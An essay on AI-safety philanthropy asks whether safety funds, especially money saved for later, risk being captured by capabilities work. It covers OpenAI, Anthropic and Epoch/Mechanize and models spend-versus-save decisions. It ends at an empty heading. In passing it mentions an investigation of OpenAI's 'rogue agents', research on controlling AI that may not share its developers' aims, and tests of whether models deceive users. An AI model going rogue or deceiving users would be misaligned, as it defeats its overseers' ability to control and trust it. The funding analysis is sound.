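# Capture by capabilities work and the choice to spend or save AI-safety funds

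## What does it mean for AI-safety money to be captured, and why does timing matter?

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from misuse by criminals to a loss of human control over AI systems. Much of its funding is charitable and comes from foundations, private donors and, increasingly, people who grew rich at AI companies. They support research groups, policy institutes and independent testers. Some of the money reaches these groups within months, while the rest is held in endowments, charitable accounts or shares that their owners have promised to give away eventually.

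Capture happens when money, staff or results that donors meant for safety work are redirected to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone who is saving money for AI safety may decide that building powerful AI is a better cause than guarding against it, or may take a stake in an AI company and then change their views. An organisation they were saving to support may itself become an AI developer. The longer the money waits, the more chances there are for capture, so the risk matters for deciding when to spend as well as whom to trust.

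### Give now, or invest and give later

A funder with $100 million could grant all of it this year, or invest it for five years and then grant it. The case for investing starts with the return. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, puts the return on large American shares over the past century at about 7% a year after inflation, and expects lower returns in future. At 7%, the $100 million would become about $140 million after five years. Waiting would then fund $40 million of extra safety work, if the money still goes to safety work and the work still comes in time.

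The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a funder marks down later results for reasons other than capture. At 3% a year, a result five years away counts for about 86% as much as the same result today. Moral philosophers typically deny that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. In MacAskill's illustration, planting a bomb that will kill a child in a century seems no less wrong than planting one that will kill a child next week. A better reason to discount is that something may make the later money useless. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for human extinction. A funder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years needs a much higher rate.

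People argued over whether to spend or save charitable money long before AI safety had any. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years, and in 1990 the two cities received $5 million and $2.3 million. The *Investing to give report* (2020), by the donor-advice organisation Founders Pledge, opens with that bequest and compares funding the best opportunities today with investing to fund better ones later. Its model follows a fictional donor, Mary, who has $1 million and would wait ten years. It multiplies three factors: the financial return, the extent to which the money still reaches high-impact uses (called persistence), and the change in how much good the best opportunities do per dollar. In the model, waiting has a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now and does nine times as much good on average, though the 90% range runs from a tenth as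 much to almost forty times as much. Waiting usually wins because of investment returns, but the high average comes mostly from learning, which is the main reason to wait. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected a decade of research to reveal much better things to fund.

The main reason to give now is that the best opportunities run out. As a field fills with money, each further dollar does less, so a donor who expects like-minded funders to arrive later should give before them. In the $100 million choice, this means opportunity growth (the yearly change in the good that one safety dollar does) may be negative. MacAskill suspects that it usually is, but he also describes a strategy, "watch then pounce", that can favour waiting anyway. Suppose the best available grant loses a fifth of its value each year, while each year brings a 10% chance of a new one twice as good as today's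 best. After seven years the chance of having found the new one is 52%, so waiting is worth 1.04 times as much as giving immediately. Large foundations were already reasoning this way in 2003. *When Time Isn't Money* (Klausner, 2003) describes the Gates Foundation paying out about 5% a year while Bill Gates promised to spend down its $24 billion endowment, if necessary, once an AIDS vaccine existed. Founders Pledge's advice weakens for budgets above $100 million, because a gift of that size can itself use up a year's best opportunities.

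### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work is research, policy or oversight meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, such as testing whether a model deceives its users or drafting a law that makes companies report accidents. Capabilities work includes training larger models and finding methods that make them learn faster. The leading companies call it frontier development.

Many projects fall between safety and capabilities work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats the two as rival uses of the same chips, but concedes that an outsider would find them hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. For example, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is both easier to control and a better product.

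Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on well-known safety benchmarks tracked general capability in several dozen language models of the time. They gave each model a general capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model, watch its "alignment" score rise and report progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

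Safety and capabilities research overlap only partly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the boost that safety research gives to general capability, and cites anomaly detection, the spotting of unusual inputs, as an area where researchers had made progress with little such boost. A funder can thus choose work that clearly serves one more than the other. But much research serves both, and much of that research happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, keeps its safety research in-house because such work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. If a donor's money ended up paying for research like that, reasonable people could disagree about whether the money had been captured.

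### Who holds the money

The best-established large grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of the money it has given away so far came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In 2024 it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it expects the 2026 figure to pass $1 billion. By comparison, a funder with $100 million is significant but far from the largest.

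A second group of holders is the companies' founders and staff. They own lab equity (shares in a company that builds frontier AI), and many of them intend to give away a good part of it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market filing describes those pledges as expressions of intent with no legal force. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it is unclear which causes they will choose. The candidates include AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

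Some foundations and funds have ties to an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* spreads that sum over medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", and the safety of AI models is one of three initial areas within AI resilience. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Small donors give directly or through pooled funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one pooled fund, begun in 2017, that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

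### Four ways for savings to fail

The simplest failure is a bad investment, where the holder still intends to spend the money on AI safety but the assets lose value. This risk is high for equity in AI labs. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a slump in AI shares would also shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies.

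Expropriation means losing the money to an outside party, such as a government or a court. A revolutionary state may seize private wealth, as Russia's did after 1917. In more stable countries, a bankruptcy court may reclaim a gift to repay the donor's creditors.

Value drift is a change in the holder's aims that the original donor would not endorse on reflection. The holder can be the donor years later or a board that has gradually replaced its founders. The older literature treats this as a manageable problem. MacAskill recommends a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to registered charities, so that the donor cannot later spend the savings on themselves. Founders Pledge thinks a well-designed fund with a legal duty to pay out to charities would remove most of the danger, so persistence affects its results less than the other two factors do.

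Such locks keep money in the charitable sector but not necessarily in AI safety, because a charity can do capabilities work. OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit. The locks also don't force anyone to spend the money soon. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so money can stay in them for decades, and its intended use can change with the adviser's views. The political theorist Rob Reich criticizes the lack of a payout requirement in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

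Capture, the fourth failure, happens when safety money, or the work it paid for, ends up serving capabilities work. It can overlap with drift, which is a change in the holder's aims, but either can happen without the other. A board that loses interest in AI and builds an opera house has drifted, but its money hasn't gone to AI developers. A funder whose aims stay the same can still suffer capture if the safety institute it supports starts building models.

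Unlike money lost in other ways, captured money may add to the danger it was meant to reduce. Founders Pledge argues that Mary has more to gain than to lose by waiting, since in the worst cases her million has little or no effect, while in the best it does many times more good than it could today. That reasoning depends on the money never doing harm. A crash that wipes out the $100 million only deprives safety work of funding, but if the money grows to $140 million and then pays for frontier development, a developer also has $140 million more for chips and engineers.

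How far below zero the result falls depends on the harm ratio, which is the harm a captured dollar does divided by the good a safety dollar does. If the ratio is zero, capture is no worse than a crash. If it is one, each captured dollar cancels the good of a safety dollar spent elsewhere. The ratio may be small for cash captured by a very large company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, and $140 million is less than 0.2% of that. The same sum could matter far more to a young company with few other backers. Skilled safety researchers who move to capabilities work may be worth more to a developer than the money that trained them.

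The capture hazard is the chance per year that saved money is captured, given that it has not been captured already. With an illustrative hazard of 5%, the chance of capture over five years is about 23% rather than 25%, because each year's 5% applies only to cases in which the money has not yet been captured.

### Drift or a change of mind?

Holders of money sometimes change their aims for good reasons, and a donor might want them to. MacAskill judges such a change by how it came about. He would defer to a later self whose values had changed through careful reflection, discussion with peers and moral argument, but would distrust a change caused by bias, cognitive decline or a shift in personality. As an example of a suspect change, he describes a person who grows richer and comes to believe that nobody has strong duties to help others.

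An owner of lab equity who concludes that frontier development deserves the money is in a similar position. The conclusion may still be correct. One reasonable check is whether the same argument persuades well-informed people who own no shares.

Some people would not see capture as a loss. Some of them think frontier development is good in itself because powerful AI will cure diseases and raise living standards; Taylor describes building powerful systems as part of the OpenAI Foundation's mission, alongside preparing for the problems they bring. Others worry about the technology but think that, since somebody will build it, careful people should get there first. Hendrycks and Mazeika attribute this argument to research teams that believe their own motives are the purest, but themselves advise safety researchers to improve safety relative to capability and leave advancing general capability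 to others. For anyone who accepts either argument for building, the harm ratio is negative, meaning that a captured dollar does good, possibly more than the safety grant it replaced. A donor who gave for safety work could still object that the holder had broken the terms of the gift.

### After the grant

Granting the $100 million this year ends the funder's own exposure to drift, but some risk of capture passes to the recipients. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. On the day such a grant arrives, nearly all of it is runway, meaning money the grantee has received but not yet spent. The grantee's leaders can change their minds about how to use it, just as a foundation's leaders can. Even after the money is spent on safety,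 the work can end up serving capabilities, because researchers take their skills to new employers and anyone can use a published method. The leakage share is the part of each dollar spent on safety work that ends up serving capabilities work. A funder who grants early to avoid capture has to count the leakage share against granting early.

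## What has happened to safety money so far?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI come up repeatedly in arguments about whether safety money ends up building AI. People who worried about the dangers of AI donated to these organisations or invested in them. Later, each organisation, or some of its staff, did work that many in the field consider dangerous. The funders had already handed over the money by then. Nobody saved money for safety and then spent it on capabilities work, so these cases are better evidence about grants and investments than about savings.

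### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that several technology giants had joined to put $1 billion into AI research. In the press release that Conn posted as *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a return, and to spread it as widely "as is possible safely". OpenAI was therefore building AI from the start, with safety as a condition on how it did so. It received much less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) counts $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts.

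In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed $30 million to OpenAI in three annual instalments of $10 million. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, so each instalment would have covered nearly a third of a year's expenses at the 2017 level.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support rather than a safety project. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, and the main benefit of the grant would come from a partnership. Open Philanthropy would get no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He expected to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems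 do what people intend.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few companies at the frontier would shape how the world handled advanced AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. A close relationship with OpenAI might also make safety research more respectable and offer better careers in it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

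Some observers thought the board seat was a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. Soon after the grant, Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price should have worried people. If OpenAI had little need of the cash, it must have been getting something else, which Hoffman thought was the public backing of a leading safety funder.

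A later defender of the grant agreed that the money mattered less than the people who cared about AI risk and went to work at OpenAI. The defender estimated that these people brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. Most of them would have gone there without the grant, but if the estimate is even roughly right, their work did far more for capabilities than $30 million could.

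The funder's side also argued, more simply, that OpenAI would have existed anyway. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had gone back through messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. Without the grant, it would more likely have run short of money sooner and created a for-profit arm earlier. Another commenter replied that research is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough that attracts big investors. If the $137 million in donations included the grant, the other $107 million would buy a 66% chance of at least one breakthrough, and the grant would raise it to 75%. If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference. The defence therefore depends partly on promised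 money, most of which never arrived. The grant's defender thought the urn was a poor model, because investors will back a research lab on a good story and smaller milestones.

Karnofsky has called it debatable whether OpenAI has done net harm. He accepts that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he valued the role the grant gave Open Philanthropy in OpenAI's early decisions. That influence didn't last. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped start a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, lost their seats.

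The company's structure had changed long before that. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need about $10 billion for computing power and staff, far more than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested $13 billion in total by 2023. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later plans, describes the nonprofit's control as one of the safeguards that kept the charitable mission ahead of profit.

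In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up much of that control. The company would run itself, and the nonprofit would hold shares and fund work in health care, education and science. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a milder conversion on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

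The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles of incorporation don't define (Fortune, 2026). Not For Private Gain's *November update* confirms that this authority includes the power to halt a model's release, but says that how OpenAI uses the new structure might matter more than the legal terms. The Foundation may rarely overrule the company, since seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the conversion.

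OpenAI defends the conversion on the grounds that it made the charity rich. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have to give away, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". The nonprofit's $130 billion stake was worth about 950 times the cash that donors had given. The conversion served donors who wanted the largest possible charitable fund very well, but those who wanted safer AI got a fund whose value depends on frontier development. Much of the money exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The leader of a coalition of critics asked whether the Foundation was independent or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

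The attorneys general won much stronger terms than OpenAI had first proposed, but the public still lost a great deal compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015 and 2019. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, and the company may now sell even human-level AI like any other product.

Musk, who had given $38 million, tried to enforce the original terms in court. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable gifts for something other than their purpose. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). He had three years to sue,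 and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, had wanted control of OpenAI, and was now trying to hurt a competitor of his AI company, xAI. They also argued that he gave his money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. The verdict did not resolve that argument. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

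It remains unclear whether a donor who gives without written conditions can object when the recipient changes course. The attorneys general won concessions, but the donor who sued has so far won none. A funder who wants to be able to object later should put the gift's purpose in writing and act as soon as the recipient departs from it.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Much of its early money came from people who were also funding AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led a $124 million investment round in 2021 that included Dustin Moskovitz. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round, about $500 million of it from his own companies. These backers received shares, unlike OpenAI's donors.

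From the start, they were funding a company that intended to work near the frontier. In 2022 the Amodeis described Anthropic as a "focused research bet" on building AI systems that are helpful, honest and harmless. Dario Amodei said the company should build models close to the state of the art, because researchers need frontier models to study their safety problems. But he also said it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than everyone else or stir up excitement about giant models.

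Anthropic now competes for the lead in AI. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, before it listed on the stock market. It sells AI agents that write software, which could help AI improve itself. It has also revised its safety policy, and critics say the new version dropped a promise to pause development if certain risks appeared. The company argues that if one developer holds back while others continue, less responsible developers will take the lead.

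Some critics think the damage began before Anthropic existed. Its founders led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020, most of the future founders published research showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. On this view, they showed every competitor what to do and then founded another one. The critics argue that no other company was ready to spend on the scale this required, and point out that Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

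Anthropic's defenders doubt that restraint would have delayed AI progress much. If others would soon have built similar models anyway, Anthropic's existence adds little to the danger, while a leading company that takes safety seriously can do research that outsiders can't and set an example for its rivals. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon others would have built such models. The defence is strong if they would have needed only a few more months, but the early investments look very harmful if it would have taken several years.

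Together the two rounds raised $704 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised when it listed, but they probably did more to advance capabilities than the same amount would today. When they took place, Anthropic had no commercial product and few investors would have backed a new laboratory on that scale.

This is hard to call capture in the strict sense. The investors bought shares in a company that openly planned to build near-frontier models, so nobody redirected their money, though the company later went further than that plan. Whether the investments did harm depends on the harm ratio, which people who accept Anthropic's argument would put below zero.

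One owner, FTX, did lose its stake, for reasons unrelated to capabilities work. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the managers of its bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. Whatever Bankman-Fried might have given to AI safety from those gains was lost.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. The startup makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for teaching AI systems to do people's jobs, and its stated goal is "the full automation of the economy". Open Philanthropy and other donors had helped pay for the work that built the founders' reputations. There is no obvious sum to put on this case, because people and their knowledge moved rather than money.

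Critics objected that people from a safety organisation were now speeding up AI. Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. It studied where AI was going, and people with differing views used its work, including those who wanted faster progress. But there was also evidence for the critics' impression. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on an online forum that many safety donors read, where little indicated that its staff might not share those donors' concerns. The critics were also suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that is one of Epoch's best-known tests.

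Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He favoured faster development on balance, though he put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%. He stayed at Epoch and said its staff held a range of views.

The founders of Mechanize believe that automation will bring enormous wealth and that the usual arguments about AI risk are weak, and they argued this publicly before starting the company. That makes the change look more like honest disagreement than rationalisation, at least by MacAskill's test of how a person came to their new view. Donors still might not have funded their earlier work had they known where it would lead.

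A narrower argument concerned Epoch's unspent money. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds to last through September 2025. Someone in the discussion after Mechanize's launch pointed out that what an organisation tells its donors can be accurate when it raises the money but out of date when it spends it. If a donor would not have funded the organisation so far ahead knowing that its views would change, the organisation might have a duty to return what is left or give it to another group. Mechanize launched about five months before that period ended, so some of the 2023 money may still have been unspent.

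A duty like this is open to good objections. Epoch was still producing the research that donors had paid for, and the change in its views was fairly modest. Organisations also adjust their plans often. One commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had narrowed its focus to AI, should refund its donors too. Shorter grants would reduce the problem, but they leave staff insecure and give funders more power over them. After FTX collapsed and left many groups short of money, people in the field urged funders to provide longer runways. Epoch is a reason to think long runways are riskier in AI than in a slower-moving field such as malaria prevention.

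### Was any of it saved?

The cases look different once they are sorted by where the money was when the change came.

| Money | Where it was | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI, including $38 million from Musk and $30 million from Open Philanthropy | Mostly spent by 2019, and all of it long before 2025 | The nonprofit created a for-profit company, then gave up most of its claim on the profits |
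| $704 million for Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, much of it from safety funders | Invested in shares | The company went from staying near the frontier to competing for the lead |
| Epoch's 2023 fundraising | Partly spent, partly runway | Three staff left to found an AI startup, and the director grew more sceptical of AI risk |

None of this money was in a fund that a donor had saved for later. The cases so far therefore show a risk to grants and investments, but give savers little reason to spend quickly to avoid capture. Waiting would have helped in two of the cases. A donor who had kept $30 million from 2017 until 2019 would have seen OpenAI's for-profit arm before deciding whether to give. A donor who paid Epoch year by year could have stopped when its director's views became clear. But both donors would have given something up. Open Philanthropy got its board seat by giving early, and Epoch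 could plan its research because it had money in hand.

The absence of captured savings is only weakly reassuring, because few large AI-safety funds existed until recently. The biggest belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, who still support safety work after about a decade. This is evidence in favour of saving, but it comes from one couple, and part of their fortune went into Anthropic.

The Musk Foundation is a more worrying example. It had $14.7 billion at the end of 2024, and its stated aims include developing safe AI, alongside renewable energy, space exploration and children's medicine. Since 2020 it has given largely to organisations connected to Musk and his businesses. A gift to one of Musk's other charities doesn't pay for frontier development, so this isn't capture. But Musk controls the foundation's money, and he once donated to a nonprofit laboratory out of concern about AI and later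 founded an AI company. If savings are captured in future, their holder may well have a similar history.

### Why nobody can give a yearly rate

A funder deciding whether to save would want to know the capture hazard. The obvious way to estimate it is to divide the number of captures by the number of organisation-years in which they could have happened. An organisation that researchers follow for eight years contributes eight organisation-years.

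If there were 15 comparable organisations over eight years (120 organisation-years), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch all counted as captured, the capture rate would be 2.5% a year. If there were 60 organisations over the same period and only one agreed capture, it would be about 0.2%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but nobody has a count good enough to rule either out.

Even if everyone agreed on the count, the rate of capture would remain uncertain because there are so few cases. If captures happen at random and at a steady rate, three in 120 organisation-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 7% a year. The rate for savings is even less certain, because there are no clear cases. Following ten funds for eight years without seeing a capture would only rule out rates above about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fund would have a 31% chance of being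 captured within a decade.

The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they succeeded. Few people would hear of a small safety group that drifted into capabilities work and then failed, or of one that quietly did what it had promised. One critic guessed, without offering a count, that for every organisation as open about its views as Epoch, at least three only pretend to care about catastrophic risk. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he would be shocked if even half of his colleagues in the field lacked a strong concern for such risks.

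The list also depends on how each organisation is classified. Someone who thinks Epoch was always a forecasting group would remove it, and someone who accepts Anthropic's case for building would remove Anthropic. OpenAI was already advancing AI when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so even there the funder knew where its money would go. A critic could just as easily add DeepMind, whose founders also spoke of safety. Counting dollars instead of organisations would change the answer again, because OpenAI and Anthropic would dominate the total.

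Most of the missing evidence concerns organisations that didn't turn to capabilities work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on safety since 2016. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, haven't become AI developers either. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 without doing so. The founders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but then became some of the first people to work full-time on its dangers. On the institute's 2017 budget, $30 million would have kept it going for roughly a decade.

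A better estimate would start with every organisation that received safety money in a given year, regardless of how things turned out. Researchers would then record what each one did with the money and where its staff went. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so much of the list for 2017 already exists. Private savings would be much harder to follow, because donors can change their minds about money they haven't yet given without telling anyone.

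## How does the risk of capture enter the calculation?

Nobody can measure the capture hazard yet, but a funder can work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. The usual starting point is the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of how much a nation should save. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (Dickens, 2020) applies it to donors who want to do as much good over time as they can with a stock of invested money. Ramsey's model can account for money that disappears, but it needs an extra term for money that goes on to do harm.

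### Ramsey's spending rule

The rule's three inputs are the return on invested money, r, the discount rate, ρ (rho), and η (eta), which describes how quickly extra spending loses its value. If a funder doubles its grants in a given year, the value of its next dollar falls by 29% if η is 0.5, by 50% if η is 1, and by 75% if η is 2. A field with many projects of similar quality has a low η, while a field with a few excellent projects and little else has a high one.

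Suppose the funder moves a dollar of spending from this year to next year. The dollar earns r while it waits, but the funder marks down the result by ρ. If the spending plan is already the best possible, no such move can improve it, so the good done by each year's last dollar must fall by r − ρ a year. That happens when spending grows by (r − ρ)/η a year. Capital, meanwhile, grows by r minus the share that the funder spends. For the share to stay the same, capital and spending have to grow at the same rate, which makes the share r − (r − ρ)/η. Rearranged, the best share of capital to spend each year is:

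(ρ + (η − 1)r) / η

Dickens credits this form of the rule to the economist Philip Trammell, whose working paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) also deals with funders who share a cause but differ in patience.

If r and ρ are both 5%, the share is 5% whatever η is, so a $100 million fund would give away $5 million a year and stay the same size. A more patient funder gives less. With η at 0.5 and a return of 5%, any ρ below 2.5% makes the share negative, because waiting another year always looks better and the funder never gives. A charity that never gives does no good, so the formula has no sensible answer here. Adding a small risk of losing the money is often enough to give it one.

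### Total loss and steady leaks

Capture may take a whole fund at once, for example when a new board gains control of an endowment and spends it on frontier development. If the annual hazard λ (lambda) is 2%, the fund has a 98% chance of escaping capture each year. Later grants happen only if the fund survives, so the funder should discount them by a further 2% a year. In the formula, ρ becomes ρ + λ. With η at 0.5 and r and ρ both at 5%, the best share to spend each year rises from 5% to 9%.

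Capture may also be gradual. For example, 2% of the endowment might go each year to projects that turn out to serve capabilities work, while the rest stays safe. The fund then grows as if its return r were 3% instead of 5%, and the discount rate ρ stays the same. The best share to spend is 7%. Dickens treats economic collapse the same way, including only a complete loss in the discount rate and counting a partial loss as a lower return.

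| How fast extra spending loses value | No capture | 2% yearly chance of total loss | 2% yearly leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (η = 0.5) | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| In proportion (η = 1) | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Quickly (η = 2) | 5% | 6% | 4% |

A risk of total loss always calls for faster spending, but a leak may not. When η is 1, a leak doesn't change how fast the funder should spend, because two effects exactly cancel. The leak makes saving less rewarding, but it also leaves later years poorer, so each dollar that reaches them does more good. With η at 1, cutting a year's budget by a given percentage loses the same amount of good whatever the budget was. A 2% leak shrinks later budgets by the same proportion under every spending plan, so it takes the same amount of good from each plan and cannot make one better than another. When η is 2, the shortage in later years matters more than the lower return,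 and the funder should spend less now to make up for it.

A reader who commented on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* doubted that the distinction mattered, because a given chance of losing all the money seemed about as bad as twice that chance of losing half. The reply was that diminishing returns make total loss worse, since the first half of a budget does more good than the second. With η at 0.5, if the funder spends everything at once, a 10% chance of losing half of a fund reduces the expected good by only about 59% as much as a 5% chance of losing all of it. With η at 1 or above, losing everything is infinitely bad in the model. That is unrealistic, but rough calculations in the same reply that limited how bad ruin could be gave about the same spending schedule.

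Capture can look like a total loss or a leak, depending partly on how many people hold the money. A single holder with a 2% annual hazard risks losing everything at once. If 50 donors with the same hazard hold $2 million each and change their minds independently, the group loses about one donor's savings a year, a 2% leak. But AI-safety donors read the same arguments and often own shares in the same companies, so several might change their minds together.

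The right η for AI safety is also uncertain. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Dickens 2021) cites a survey of experts whose mean estimate was 1.35 and median 1.0, and a review that found support for values from 1 to 4. Those figures describe how people value their own spending as they get richer. They may be a poor guide to safety grants, whose value depends on how many good projects need funding.

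### What the existing estimates measure

Dickens's smallest estimate is for expropriation, at no more than 0.05% a year. It is based on the market histories of 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018, weighted by market size. Only Russia and China seized private assets nationwide, both after communist revolutions. Both were relatively poor at the time, so a fund in a rich democracy probably faces less risk. Governments also seize assets from particular people, which market histories don't show. Dickens suggests doubling the estimate to 0.1% to allow for that, but suspects 0.1% is too high.

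Dickens uses a rate of 0.5% a year for institutions drifting from their founders' aims or losing their money. The figure comes from an interview in which Trammell described taking "a cursory look" at foundations and other institutions set up over roughly the past thousand years. He called the result very tentative. It applies only to institutions that were meant to last a long time and had fairly well-defined values, which may not be true of many AI-safety funds. Dickens also mentions an estimate that nations cease to exist at a rate of about 0.5% a year, but the two figures may agree by chance.

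The estimated rate of drift for individuals, about 10% a year, comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. In surveys from 2014 to 2018, about 60% of members were still involved after four or five years, a loss of roughly 11% a year. One person's poll of their own contacts found that 45% remained after five years, a loss of about 15% a year. A third source found that 40% of people who had promised to donate part of their income did not report doing so, though some had probably donated without reporting it. One survey found that wealthier members were less likely to drift, so the rate per dollar may be lower than the rate per person.

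These rates lead to very different advice. Over ten years, a 0.5% annual rate gives a 5% chance of losing the money, and a 10% rate gives a 65% chance. But none of the rates measures capture. The old foundations in Trammell's sample couldn't buy shares in an AI company, and their trustees didn't have friends who worked at one. Capture could be much rarer than drift, because most people who lose interest in safety don't want to fund frontier development. It could also be more common than 0.5% a year, because AI companies offer money and status, and argue that building AI is the responsible thing to do.

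Financial markets don't help much either. In theory, how people save and invest shows how much they discount the future, so a donor could start from the market's rate and adjust it. Dickens tried this with investment returns from 16 countries since 1870. The median implied rate was about 4% if η was 0.5 and about −2% if η was 3, which is too wide a range to be useful. Even a precise market rate would leave out value drift, because ordinary investors who come to care about different things can spend their savings on those instead and be just as satisfied. Only a donor who wants the money to serve today's purpose has a reason to treat the change as a loss.

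### Adding the harm

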